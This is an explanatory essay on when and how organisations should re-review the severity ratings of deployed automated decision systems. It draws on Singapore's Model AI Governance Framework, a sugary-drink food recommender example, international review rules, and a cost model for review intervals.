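# Re-reviewing deployed automated decisions when judgements of harm change

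## What a severity rating is and how it goes out of date

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions or recommendations about people, or helps a person make them. Banks use these systems to process loan applications, insurers to approve policies, and shops to choose which products each customer sees. Before launch, many organisations estimate how much harm a system could do and give it a severity rating. The rating determines how much testing the system must get, how closely staff must watch it, and whether a person must approve its decisions. Canada's federal government assigns impact levels for this purpose, and the European Union's AI law separates high-risk uses from the rest.

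A severity rating records a judgement at one moment. The software can then run unchanged for years while researchers find new evidence of harm or the public comes to see a known effect as more serious than it seemed at launch. The rating is then out of date, although nothing in the system has broken. A re-review reassesses the rating of a system already in use, which is different from checking the system's accuracy.

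### Singapore's matrix of severity and probability

Singapore has published one of the simpler rating schemes, with an example of a rating that goes out of date. Its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), or Model Framework, as voluntary guidance for companies that deploy AI at scale. PDPC published a second edition in 2020.

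Under both editions, a company places each system on a matrix whose axes are severity (how bad a harm is if it happens) and probability (how likely the harm is). Each axis has a low and a high half, which gives four cells. A diagnostic tool that misses a cancer in one patient in ten thousand has high severity and low probability. A clothing recommender that gets a customer's taste wrong half the time has low severity and high probability. The two axes need separate ratings because better engineering can make a missed cancer rarer without making it less bad for the patient who has it.

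The company then chooses how far people take part in the decisions. PDPC describes three degrees of human involvement:

- Human in the loop: the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use software to list possible diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis. The software has to give the doctor enough to decide on, such as the factors it used and their weights.
- Human over the loop: the system runs by itself under a supervisor who can adjust it or take over when something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is a driver who changes the route that a satellite navigation system has planned.
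- Human out of the loop: the system carries out its decisions and no person can override them. Product recommenders work this way, and so does software that sets an airline's schedule from forecasts of demand.

PDPC gives no rule that ties each cell of the matrix to one of these degrees, so the company judges the impact and chooses. A later PDPC leaflet, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), comes closer to a rule by placing the three degrees along a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", with the human out of the loop at the low end and in the loop at the high end. The single scale is easier to use, but it doesn't separate severity from probability, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same rating.

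In a footnote to the second edition, PDPC also considers the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether it is reversible, and whether a person could usefully take part, which is doubtful in high-speed trading. Cost matters too. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide written with the Singapore authorities, suggests keeping a human in the loop where judgement clearly improves the decision, as in pricing bids for commodities worth millions of dollars, and leaving the human out where a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions, such as forecasts of spare parts. As a middle course, it proposes that staff review any result that falls below a confidence threshold.

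A risk rating can determine who reviews a project. In the second edition, PDPC describes how Mastercard scores each proposed AI project for risk. High-risk projects go to a governance council that includes the chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects skip the council and proceed to model development. If a company works this way and never revisits its low ratings, its most senior reviewers will not see the projects it has rated too low.

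### The food recommender

The Model Framework illustrates the matrix with an online shop that wants to fully automate food recommendations to its customers, based on their browsing and purchase histories. The shop defines harm as a recommendation that does not meet a customer's perceived needs. It rates severity as low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability of harm may be high or low, depending on how well the software works, but because severity is so low, the shop takes the human out of the loop in either case.

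After launch, the software keeps promoting sugary drinks to some customers, and public concern about diabetes grows. The shop may now have to retune the model, which means changing its thresholds, objective, inputs or training data, so that it promotes fewer sugary drinks.

The edition now in use omits this second half of the story. It appears in IMDA's *Annex C*, a single undated example from the Info-communications Media Development Authority, the regulator that Singapore's data protection statute designates as the PDPC. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), a media release of 23 January 2019, lists the annex among its attachments. The first edition of the Model Framework came out in Davos that same day and prints the same example in its main text, so the annex is a companion to that edition, not a later amendment. In the annex, the concern about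 diabetes grows "after the AI models were deployed" and the shop "may have to consider" retuning. The first edition only implies this timing, but says the shop "should consider" retuning.

PDPC's second edition, published in January 2020, keeps the example of the shop but leaves out the drinks. The illustration ends with the company regularly re-assessing severity and probability "as societal norms and values evolve". (PDPC's list of changes includes the removal of an "Annex C", but that was a healthcare case study at the back of the first edition, unrelated to IMDA's annex.) PDPC's April 2020 leaflet gives the food example without a review step. A company that works from the current edition therefore finds advice to re-assess, but no case in which re-assessing changed anything.

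The 2020 edition still matters because Singapore has built on it. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) treats the original framework as the groundwork for "traditional AI". *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, presents the guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as an extension of the 2020 framework. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners describes the May 2026 version the same way in *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Reversibility, previously confined to a footnote, has also become more prominent. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists it among the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the field's tolerance for error.

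The shop counted only unwanted recommendations as harm. A customer who likes sweet drinks and buys a recommended one has had a perceived need met, so by that definition no harm has occurred. If the shop repeated its original assessment after concern about diabetes had grown, it would get the same low rating. To find this problem, a re-review has to begin by asking what the company now counts as harm.

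The shop's reason for the low rating, that customers can refuse, also needs to be reconsidered. It is a good reason when the harm is an irrelevant suggestion, which takes only a moment's attention. When the harm is damage to health, being able to refuse makes the harm less likely but doesn't make diabetes milder for a person who develops it. The shop had therefore used a factor that affects probability to decide severity. PDPC calls the case a simple illustration with "bright-line norms and values" and invites companies to try the method on harder ones, but the food shop is already a harder case once the drinks are put back in.

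### Five ways a rating ages

New evidence of harm is the most straightforward reason a rating goes out of date. Two years after launch, the shop's sales records might show that customers who saw the recommendations buy twice as many sweet drinks as before, while similar customers who did not see them buy the same number as before. The evidence might also come from medical research on the drinks' effects. In both cases people's values have not changed, but the company has learnt a fact it did not know when it set the rating.

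Norms can also change while the facts stay the same. PDPC ties the assessment to the company's values, which may reflect the norms of the places where it operates, and notes that advertisements for gaming may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Norms can also differ in this way between two dates in the same country. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a civil-society group, said in its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) that companies should not make static assumptions about what people in a country prefer. In the food example, "heightened concerns about diabetes" could mean new evidence or a change of norms. People may worry more because studies have found more, or because they now expect shops to share the responsibility. IMDA's annex does not separate the two, but a company has to, because a medical finding and a shift in public expectations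 need different kinds of checking.

A rating can go out of date because the system reaches more people, or people who are easier to hurt. Suppose the shop built its recommender for 20,000 adult customers in one city, and now runs the same software for two million across the country and in an app through which children order school lunches. Severity depends on how many people a harm reaches as well as on how serious and how reversible it is. The matrix is a poor guide here because its severity axis concerns harm to an individual, so a company that updates only its position on the matrix can grow a hundredfold and see no reason to change that position. The Model Framework does tell companies to ask who is most vulnerable and how large the impact is, but in a list of staff responsibilities, apart from the matrix.

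A rating can also go out of date when someone puts the system's output to a new use. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that classification schemes assume a system behaves much the same wherever it runs, whereas a model that is low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once it is built into a longer chain of decisions. The paper makes this argument in general terms, but suppose the food shop sold its predictions to a health insurer, which then charged more to anyone marked as a likely buyer of sugary drinks. The original reason for the low rating, that customers can ignore a recommendation, would no longer hold because they could not ignore a higher premium. The Model Framework mentions a more familiar case from lending, where a person's credit rating may lead to refusal by other lenders as well as the first. The company that rated the model may not know of the new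 use, particularly where several firms share the work of building and running a system, as the Non-Profit Working Group on AI expects.

Finally, some effects are visible only across a group. Both editions of PDPC's guidance give the example of a stock recommender. Advice to buy a share may be harmless to each investor who follows it, but if enough investors follow it at the same moment, the whole market becomes more volatile. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI proposed adding social media newsfeeds, whose optimisation can affect political polarisation and elections. A group effect is different from growth in the number of people affected, which multiplies a harm that each person already suffers. In the food shop, if the recommender moved enough customers towards sweet drinks, the shop could stop carrying some of the unsweetened ones, and people who had never followed a recommendation would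 have less to choose from. No single customer's record would show this, and few customers would know to complain.

### Why accuracy monitoring misses the change

Most companies that monitor a deployed model look for drift, a change in the input data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes that can make predictions less accurate. The World Economic Forum guide describes several ways to find it. Staff can set performance indicators and an alert for when they fall. They can compare incoming data with the training data and look for new categories, values outside the historical range, or a changed distribution. They can run a "challenger" model, trained on newer data, alongside the main one; if the challenger consistently performs better, the old data no longer describes current conditions. They can also train a separate model to classify rows of data as coming from the training period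 or the present; if it cannot distinguish them, the data has not changed.

All of these methods compare the model with data about its inputs and outcomes. How bad the outcomes are does not enter into any of them, and some simple arithmetic shows what that leaves out. Write the monthly harm from sugary-drink recommendations as

N × s × a × h

where N is the number of recommendations customers see, s the share that are for sugary drinks, a the share of those that end in a purchase, and h the harm per drink. Take invented figures: a million recommendations, a fifth of them for sugary drinks, and a purchase rate that rises from 5% to 8% as the model learns. Sales of sugary drinks through the recommender go from 10,000 a month to 16,000. The team that runs the model sees a 60% improvement in its main indicator, and the harm has risen by the same 60%. If new evidence or a change in norms meanwhile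 doubles the company's estimate of h, the harm is 3.2 times what it was at launch, and no alert has gone off. The sum overstates the effect, since some customers would have bought the drinks anyway. But as long as some of the extra purchases are due to the recommender, accuracy and harm rise together.

Worse still, the harm a system does can make its predictions more accurate. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's criticism of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. By her account, the tool gives high scores to people who probably lack work and who live where encounters with the police are frequent. High scores lead to longer sentences, longer sentences make it harder to find a job after release, and people without jobs are more likely to return to prison. Each return then counts as a correct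 prediction. O'Neil's account doesn't measure the size of this effect, but the same mechanism could operate in the food shop. Every sweet drink that a customer accepts enters the purchase history on which the shop trains the next version, so the customer becomes more predictable as a buyer of sweet drinks, partly because of the earlier predictions. The Model Framework warns of this "reinforcement bias" where a company retrains on data that has already passed through its model.

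Drift and a changed judgement of severity are different faults. When a model drifts, its predictions of what customers will do become wrong. The company can find the evidence in its own data, and retraining on newer data will often fix the problem. When the judgement of severity changes, the predictions may still be entirely right. The evidence is in medical journals, complaints, public debate or a changed list of users, and retraining on newer data only makes the model better at what has become the problem. The World Economic Forum guide lists a regular review of severity in the light of evolving norms as a consideration after deployment, separate from performance indicators and data tracking. The Model Framework likewise gives changed risks and corporate values as reasons to tune a model, in addition to changes in customer behaviour.

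The two can occur together, and a company may then mistake one for the other. If public concern about diabetes leads many customers to switch to water, the purchase data will shift and trigger the drift alerts. The shop retrains the model, total promotion of sugary drinks falls, and the problem appears solved. But the retrained model now directs those promotions to the customers who still buy sugary drinks, and they may well be the people most at risk.

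### Ratings that are too high

A rating can also become too high. A feared harm may not appear, the company may find a way to reverse it, the most vulnerable users may leave the system, or the public may stop objecting to something it once found alarming. Suppose a food shop had a dietitian approve every recommendation to customers who reported diabetes, then stopped showing those customers sugary products. If the rating stayed the same, the dietitian would still have to approve every recommendation, including those for vegetables. According to the World Economic Forum guide, human review of every transaction is costly where volumes are high and decisions have to be made in real time. Unnecessary review also leaves staff less time for systems that need it more.

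However, a clean record alone is weak grounds for lowering a severity rating. Years without an accident are evidence about how likely an accident is, but not about how bad it would be. They also tend to make people less watchful. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) quotes IMDA's warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it "has performed reliably in the past". Some ratings also fall with no real reduction in harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes companies splitting high-risk systems into parts or rebranding them to stay under a regulatory threshold. The food shop could fairly lower its rating because those customers no longer saw the sugary products, but not merely because no customer had yet complained.

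## Setting the interval between reviews

Accuracy monitoring cannot show that a severity rating is out of date, so the simplest safeguard is for the organisation to re-review each system after a set time, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. An interval that is too long leaves people exposed to a harm that nobody has noticed, while one that is too short takes up staff time confirming ratings that are still right.

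### Review duties now in force

Canada leaves the interval to the department that runs the system. Departments rate each system with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns one of four impact levels. They must then "review, approve and update" the published assessment on a schedule, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Until the Secretariat amended its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in June 2025, departments had only to review and update the assessment.

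US federal agencies also choose their own schedule. In memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget requires an impact assessment for each high-impact use of AI, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the system, but the memorandum sets no maximum interval.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from their recommender systems. In the UK, the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act. Its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* covers when a service has to review its assessment or carry out a new one. *Risk Assessments*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the scheme's second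 year, quotes Ofcom's reminder that services must review at least once a year. Ofcom's consultation draft had proposed the same limit. Ofcom consulted on a revised version of the guidance until 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on Draft Updated Risk Assessment Guidance*.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) allows three years between reviews. Its regulations cover several uses of personal information, including automated technology that makes significant decisions about consumers, such as whom to hire. A business that was already using such technology when the rules took effect has until 31 December 2027 to complete its first assessment, so its first scheduled review could come as late as the end of 2030.

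Some companies set their own maximum interval between reviews. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for example, requires product teams to update their impact assessments at least once a year.

| Rule | Who must review | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Federal departments | The department chooses |
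| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | One year |
| UK: guidance under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom) | Search services and services that carry users' content | One year |
| California: privacy regulations (California Privacy Protection Agency) | Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, among others | Three years |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 (OMB) | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | The agency chooses |
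| Microsoft: Responsible AI Standard | The company's product teams | One year |

Most of these rules also require an earlier review when the system or its use changes, but they differ in what the organisation has to assess. The EU and UK duties concern an online service as a whole, which may contain dozens of automated systems, and California's assessments weigh risks to privacy against the benefits of using the data. A company could meet any of these deadlines without giving each system a new severity rating. Ofcom's *Record keeping and review guidance* also covers another kind of review, in which a service checks whether it is complying with its safety duties.

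### Canada's reasons for reviewing more often

Canadian departments choose their own review interval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that they may review more often when service volumes are high, when a system affects many clients, when its environment changes rapidly, or when its impact level is 3 or 4.

A system can make many decisions about few clients. One that recalculates benefits for 5,000 people every week makes 260,000 decisions a year but puts only those 5,000 people at risk. A system that decides once on each of 260,000 passport applications makes as many decisions and can harm about fifty times as many people. In the weekly system, however, the same error can harm the same person repeatedly.

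Volume, client numbers and impact level all affect how much harm an outdated rating can do. A fast-changing environment makes the rating go out of date sooner. The guidance doesn't list the cost of the review among its reasons, but it suggests reducing that cost by aligning the review with the monitoring and reporting the department already has to do.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making originally required the Treasury Board Secretariat to review the directive itself every six months. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report for consultation by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, explains why this was too often. Departments had published only five impact assessments since the directive took effect, so there was little new experience to learn from. The amendments from the first review had taken more than 18 months to finalise, and the use of AI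 in government had moved on by then. The team was almost permanently in "review mode", which left it less time to help departments apply the rules, and the frequent changes made the rules harder to plan around.

The report proposed a longer interval of two years between reviews, and the government agreed. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* records this change and also lets the government's chief information officer request a review sooner. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* notes that the fourth review led to the amendments of 24 June 2025. Re-rating one system is a smaller job than amending a national policy, but it can also take longer than the interval between reviews, and a department that needs nine months to finish a review gains little from scheduling one every six months.

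### How fast medical evidence ages

The right interval depends on how often ratings become wrong. Medical researchers have measured something similar, namely how long published evidence stays valid.

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. A systematic review combines the results of all the trials of a treatment. The researchers searched for newer trials and recorded any signal that a review needed updating. A signal could be numerical, such as a main result that gained or lost statistical significance or an effect that changed in size by at least half. It could also be a finding that would alter treatment decisions, such as new information about harm.

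Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day of publication.

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) examined whether 17 guidelines for doctors, issued by a US federal agency, were still valid. The researchers surveyed members of the panels that had written the guidelines and searched the literature for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

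If evidence goes out of date at a constant rate, a median of 5.5 to 5.8 years means that 12% to 13% of what is still valid becomes outdated each year. A constant rate fits the systematic reviews well, since it would put 22% of them out of date within two years and the observed figure was 23%. It fits the guidelines badly, because a tenth of them would have been outdated in under eleven months, and this actually took 3.6 years. The guidelines aged slowly at first and quickly later, so few of them would have been outdated by a first check after three years, compared with almost a third of the systematic reviews.

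These figures apply most directly when the harm is medical. Research on the health effects of sugary drinks, for instance, may go out of date about as fast as other medical research. But a new study might not change the food shop's rating. On a scale with only two or four levels, a finding that doubles the estimated harm may leave the system at the same level.

Other differences suggest that severity ratings go out of date sooner than medical conclusions. The medical studies measured changes in evidence, but a rating can also become wrong because norms change, more people use the system, or another company puts its output to a new use. Outdated conclusions are also easier to find in medicine because it has a steady supply of trials. Few researchers study the effects of any one company's recommender, so a search that finds nothing new may only mean that nobody has looked. The medical rate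 of about one in eight a year is therefore only a reasonable starting guess for severity ratings.

### A formula for the interval

A simple model shows how the cost of reviews, the rate of ageing and the size of the harm combine. Suppose an organisation re-reviews a system every T years, and each review costs C. It then spends C/T a year on reviews. Let L be the chance each year that the rating becomes wrong, and H the yearly harm that follows while nobody notices. If the change is equally likely to come at any time between two reviews, it goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, which adds an expected harm of L × H × T/2 a year. The total is

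yearly cost ≈ C/T + LHT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + LH/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C / LH)

At this interval, the organisation spends as much on reviews as it expects to lose through unnoticed harm. Because of the square root, a system with four times the potential harm needs reviewing only twice as often.

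Suppose a review of the food recommender costs $20,000 and the rating has a 20% chance of becoming wrong each year. This is somewhat above the medical rate, to allow for changes in norms and use. If a wrong rating leads to $400,000 of harm a year, then T = √(40,000 / 80,000) = 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months. Reviews and unnoticed harm each cost about $28,000 a year, or about $57,000 in total before rounding. If the harm is $40,000 a year, T = √(40,000 / 8,000) = 2.2 years, and the total cost falls to about $18,000 a year.

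The shop doesn't need to use the best interval exactly. In the $400,000 case, a yearly review costs $60,000 a year, only 6% more than the best interval. An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25% to the cost.

The model makes several assumptions:

- The chance of the rating becoming wrong is the same every year. The medical guidelines show that it may start low and rise, in which case the first review can come later and the next ones should follow more closely.
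- The chance of a change between two reviews is small. Without this shortcut, the intervals in the example become 8.9 months and 2.7 years, so the simple formula is slightly too cautious for long intervals.
- Harm stays at H until a review finds it. If the shop is adding customers quickly, the harm grows while it goes unnoticed and the interval should be shorter.
- Harm can be added up in money and traded against staff time. A company may reasonably refuse that trade where the harm is death or wrongful imprisonment, and cap the interval whatever the formula gives.
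- Every scheduled review takes place, finds the change and leads to an immediate correction.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Let q be the chance that a scheduled review takes place and finds the change. The average delay is then T × (1/q − 1/2), which equals the T/2 used above when q is 1 and is three times as long when q is one half. With q at one half, the best interval for the $400,000 system falls to about 4.9 months, and the total cost rises from $57,000 to $98,000 a year.

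A better review may therefore be worth more than an extra one. If the shop spent $40,000 on a review that always found the change, its best interval would be a year and its total cost $80,000, which is less than it would pay for frequent cheap reviews that miss half the problems. Even this comparison overstates the value of the cheap reviews, because it assumes that each has an independent chance of finding the problem. Reviews that keep the shop's original definition of harm would all miss the diabetes problem.

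Slow reviews add harm that a shorter interval between reviews cannot remove. In the $400,000 example, each month between the start of a review and the correction adds about $6,700 to the expected yearly harm.

### Why the inputs are uncertain for low-rated systems

An organisation estimates L, the chance that a rating becomes wrong, by re-reviewing systems and counting how many ratings it has to change. If it seldom re-reviews its low-rated systems, it will find few ratings to change and may mistake this for evidence that the ratings are stable.

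H is even harder to estimate. It is the harm the system would do if its rating were wrong, so it can't be taken from the existing rating. The food shop thought the worst outcome was an unwanted recommendation, so at launch it would have put H close to zero. Suppose it chose $4,000 a year when the true figure was $400,000. The formula would give an interval of seven years instead of 8.5 months. Calculated without shortcuts, the average cost of reviews and unnoticed harm would then be about $190,000 a year, against $55,000 at the best interval.

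The more exact calculation implies that this shop should never review. If ratings have a 20% chance of becoming wrong each year, a review keeps the rating right for five years on average, so it prevents at most five years of harm. With H at $4,000, preventing that harm is worth $20,000, exactly what the review costs. If the shop's estimate of H is any lower, the review costs more than it could save, and a shop that trusted its estimate would have no reason to find out that the estimate was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

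The shop can avoid this circular reasoning by estimating H from a plausible bad case. It can ask who uses the recommender, how the products could harm the most vulnerable of them, and how much of that harm tighter controls would prevent. The estimate will be rough, but the interval depends on the inverse square root of H, so an estimate four times too low makes the interval only twice as long as it should be.

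### Fixed intervals, risk-based intervals and approvals that lapse

A fixed interval is the same for every system, so a wrong estimate of harm cannot distort it. For the two example systems, yearly reviews would cost $84,000 a year in total, against about $74,000 if each had its own best interval, which is a modest extra cost for that protection. A fixed interval is also easy for an outsider to check. In California, businesses must keep both the original and updated versions of their assessments. They must also tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many they have conducted or updated, with the first submission due by 1 April 2028. An executive must attest to the submission under penalty of perjury.

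A single limit can be far too long for some systems. With a three-year interval, the $400,000 system would cost about twice as much as it would at its best interval. A business can review sooner, but one that does only what the law requires will wait until the deadline.

Reviewing systems more often when their risk level is higher focuses effort where the known harm is greatest. Canada advises this for Level 3 and 4 systems. If the ratings are right, this approach takes less work than a fixed interval. But if a system is rated too low, it gets weak controls and also waits longer for the review that could correct the rating.

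Both approaches also have the weakness that a system normally keeps running when its review is late. If approvals expire, the organisation loses permission to use the system unless someone renews it. Some government rules already expire this way. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying large language models, expires two years after it was issued unless the office's director provides otherwise.

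Among rules for the systems themselves, the US rule on waivers comes close to an approval that lapses unless renewed. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a high-impact system, for example where the safeguard would increase the overall risk. The officer must personally certify every year that the waiver is still valid, but OMB doesn't say that a waiver ends automatically without this certification. Canada's newer duty to approve each updated assessment also doesn't create a lapsing approval if the system can keep running without the new approval.

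An approval that expires unless renewed makes a review more likely, but it may also lower the quality of the review. A manager who has to renew forty approvals before the end of the month, or see forty services stop, is likely to sign them all. Stopping a system can also do harm, for instance when the system pays benefits.

A milder version keeps the service running under tighter controls. If nobody renewed the food recommender's approval, the shop could show every customer the same list of popular products, without sugary drinks, until the review was done. Customers could still shop, and the team would have a reason to finish the review. This works only where a safe fallback exists, so the organisation should choose and test one before launch.

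### Why low ratings get the least scrutiny

The systems with the longest review intervals are usually those whose ratings received the least scrutiny. Before the 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required no peer review for Level I systems and no special approval to operate Level I or Level II systems. As at Mastercard, systems with a low rating therefore bypassed people who might have challenged it.

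The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question in the assessment. So for questions about risk, the less a department knows about a system, the lower the system's impact level may be. If the department then followed the advice on frequency, it could also wait longer before asking the question again.

In US agencies, a finding that a system is not high-impact can remove its scheduled review. OMB requires impact assessments only for high-impact uses, and the reassessment schedule is part of the assessment. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding who qualifies for a federal benefit, but an official can determine in writing that a particular system is not. The agency must publish a summary of that decision, and its chief AI officer may revisit it at any time, but OMB sets no deadline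 for doing so, so the decision may stand indefinitely. By contrast, a waiver for a system that the agency admits is high-impact is checked every year.

Some signs suggest that organisations rate their own risk too low. Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a campaign group's briefing on Ofcom's review of the first year's assessments, notes that one major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a blog post by a company that sells services in this field, reports that Ofcom reviewed 104 submissions and asked five providers to reconsider their conclusions about risk levels. That figure does not show how many ratings were wrong, because a regulator reading a company's own assessment can catch a weak argument more easily than a missing fact.

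### Sampling low-rated systems

An organisation can check low ratings by re-reviewing a random sample of low-rated systems each year instead of all of them. Suppose a government department has 300 such systems and a full re-review costs $20,000. Re-reviewing every system would cost $6 million a year, but re-reviewing 30 chosen at random would cost $600,000. If 5% of the ratings are wrong, the sample has about a 79% chance of including at least one wrong rating (1 − 0.95³⁰).

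The reviewers should come from outside the team that runs the system, and they should decide what counts as harm before they read the old assessment. For its high-impact assessments, OMB already requires a reviewer who took no part in development, and an agency could use the same people for re-reviews.

The department can use the results to estimate the numbers missing from the formula. Suppose the reviewers find that six of the 30 ratings are wrong. The best estimate for all 300 systems is then 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. If the department had last rated the systems two years earlier on average, and the ratings were right at that time, 20% wrong corresponds to a chance of about 11% per year that a rating becomes wrong. The department can also estimate H from the kind and size of harm that the old ratings missed in the six systems. It can then recalculate the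 interval for all its low-rated systems, including the 270 that it did not draw.

Even if all 30 ratings in the sample are right, the true share of wrong ratings could still be almost one in ten at the usual 95% level of confidence. The department would need several years in a row with no wrong ratings in the sample before it could reasonably lengthen the interval.

Sampling is also weak protection for any single system. If the department samples 30 of 300 systems a year, each is selected once every ten years on average, so each still needs its own scheduled review date. The department can give systems with more users a higher chance of selection, so that a recommender with two million customers is selected more often than one with 20,000. It then has to correct for the unequal chances when it estimates the overall share of wrong ratings, or the large systems will count for too much.

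Canada already applies a similar idea to individual cases. In one system that handles benefit claims, staff manually check a random sample of the claims for which the software predicts no change in the benefit, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that system. Without these checks, the department would learn of mistakes in this group mainly when clients asked about their files. The checks can reveal errors in individual claims, but to find out whether its rating of the software is wrong, the department would have to select whole systems at random and rate them again.

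## Choosing the events that bring a review forward

A health agency might publish a finding about sugary drinks the week after the food shop finishes its yearly review. If the shop relied only on its schedule, it wouldn't review the rating again for almost a year. An organisation can shorten that wait by defining triggers, which are events that bring a re-review forward. It should choose them in advance, because once an event has happened, the team that runs the system may find reasons not to count it.

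### The launch record

A low rating rests on assumptions, any of which can stop being true. The organisation can list them at launch and write beside each one an indicator that would show it failing, a threshold, and the name of the person who watches the indicator. For the food recommender, the record might look like this, with invented thresholds and with job titles in place of names:

| Assumption at launch | Indicator | Threshold | Who watches it |
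|---|---|---|---|
| Customers choose freely | Share of customers who buy sugary drinks, compared with a group that sees no recommendations | 5.4 percentage points higher | Head of data analysis |
| The recommender targets no vulnerable group | Share of sugary-drink recommendations that go to the heaviest-buying tenth of customers | Half as much again as at launch | Customer service manager |
| The users are adults in one city | Number of customers, and new apps or sales channels | Twice as many customers, or any channel for children | Head of sales |
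| The worst outcome is an unwanted suggestion | Health agencies' findings and major studies | One official finding, or one large study, of serious harm | Company dietitian |
| Only the shop uses the predictions | Contracts and requests for data | Any new recipient | Data protection officer |
| The public accepts the promotion of sweet drinks | Bills, regulators' statements and industry codes | An official consultation or a bill | Head of legal affairs |

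The shop cannot measure free choice directly, so the first row needs a version that it can test. One such version is that recommendations affect which drink a customer buys, but not whether the customer buys a sugary one. Each month the shop could hide the recommendations from 400 of its 20,000 customers, chosen afresh at random, and compare the two groups. Suppose 30% of customers buy a sugary drink in a normal month. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

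√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/19,600)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Chance alone will put the larger group ahead by at least 2.33 standard errors, or 5.4 points, about one month in a hundred. A lower threshold would detect a smaller effect but be crossed by chance more often.

An assumption belongs in the record if the rating would change if it were false. The hardest assumptions to list are those that seem too obvious to write down, such as the food shop's belief that an unwanted suggestion was the worst that could happen. To find them, the team can ask an outsider to argue for a high rating. The team then records each argument it rejects, with its reason for rejecting it as the assumption.

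Some organisations have no such list to start from, so they have no recorded risks to assign anyone to watch. When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at automated recruitment, it found that many employers had left the risk section of their impact assessments unfinished or had identified no risks. Several assessments were also significantly out of date.

### Who notices each kind of change

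Engineers are the first to know about changes to the system, so the check can be part of their release procedure. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department needs an updated impact assessment if it upgrades what the system can analyse, applies the system to a different population or uses it for another service. It doesn't need one for routine maintenance, security patches, an unaltered move to cloud hosting or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities largely unchanged.

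The exemption for retraining is risky for a recommender. In the earlier example, the purchase rate for recommended sugary drinks rose from 5% to 8% as the model learnt, although it gained no new capabilities. Engineers can catch this by comparing the old and new versions' recommendations for the same customers before release. If the share of sugary drinks changes by more than an agreed amount, they report it to whoever is responsible for the rating.

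Engineers may know much less about who is affected. A school contract or a sale of predictions to an insurer looks to them like extra traffic, while the sales staff know what they have signed. The number of people affected can also grow without any decision, as when a popular app gains its millionth user. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines for researchers, gives the success of an activity as one reason why this number may change. The organisation therefore needs a numerical threshold for growth as well as a rule about new contracts.

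Customer service staff, or the caseworkers who use the system's recommendations, are the first to hear of complaints and incidents. They can pass on a pattern only if the complaint form has a place for it. If the food shop's form offers "wrong item", "late delivery" and "unwanted recommendation", a parent's worry about a child's drinks will probably end up in the last category with thousands of trivial complaints.

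Someone who understands the subject has to read the outside evidence. For the food shop that is a dietitian, and for a tool that predicts reoffending it might be a criminologist. A small company without such a person could subscribe to the national health agency's alerts, or share a reader with other members of its trade association. The reader only has to decide whether a finding is serious enough to look into, since weighing the evidence is part of the review.

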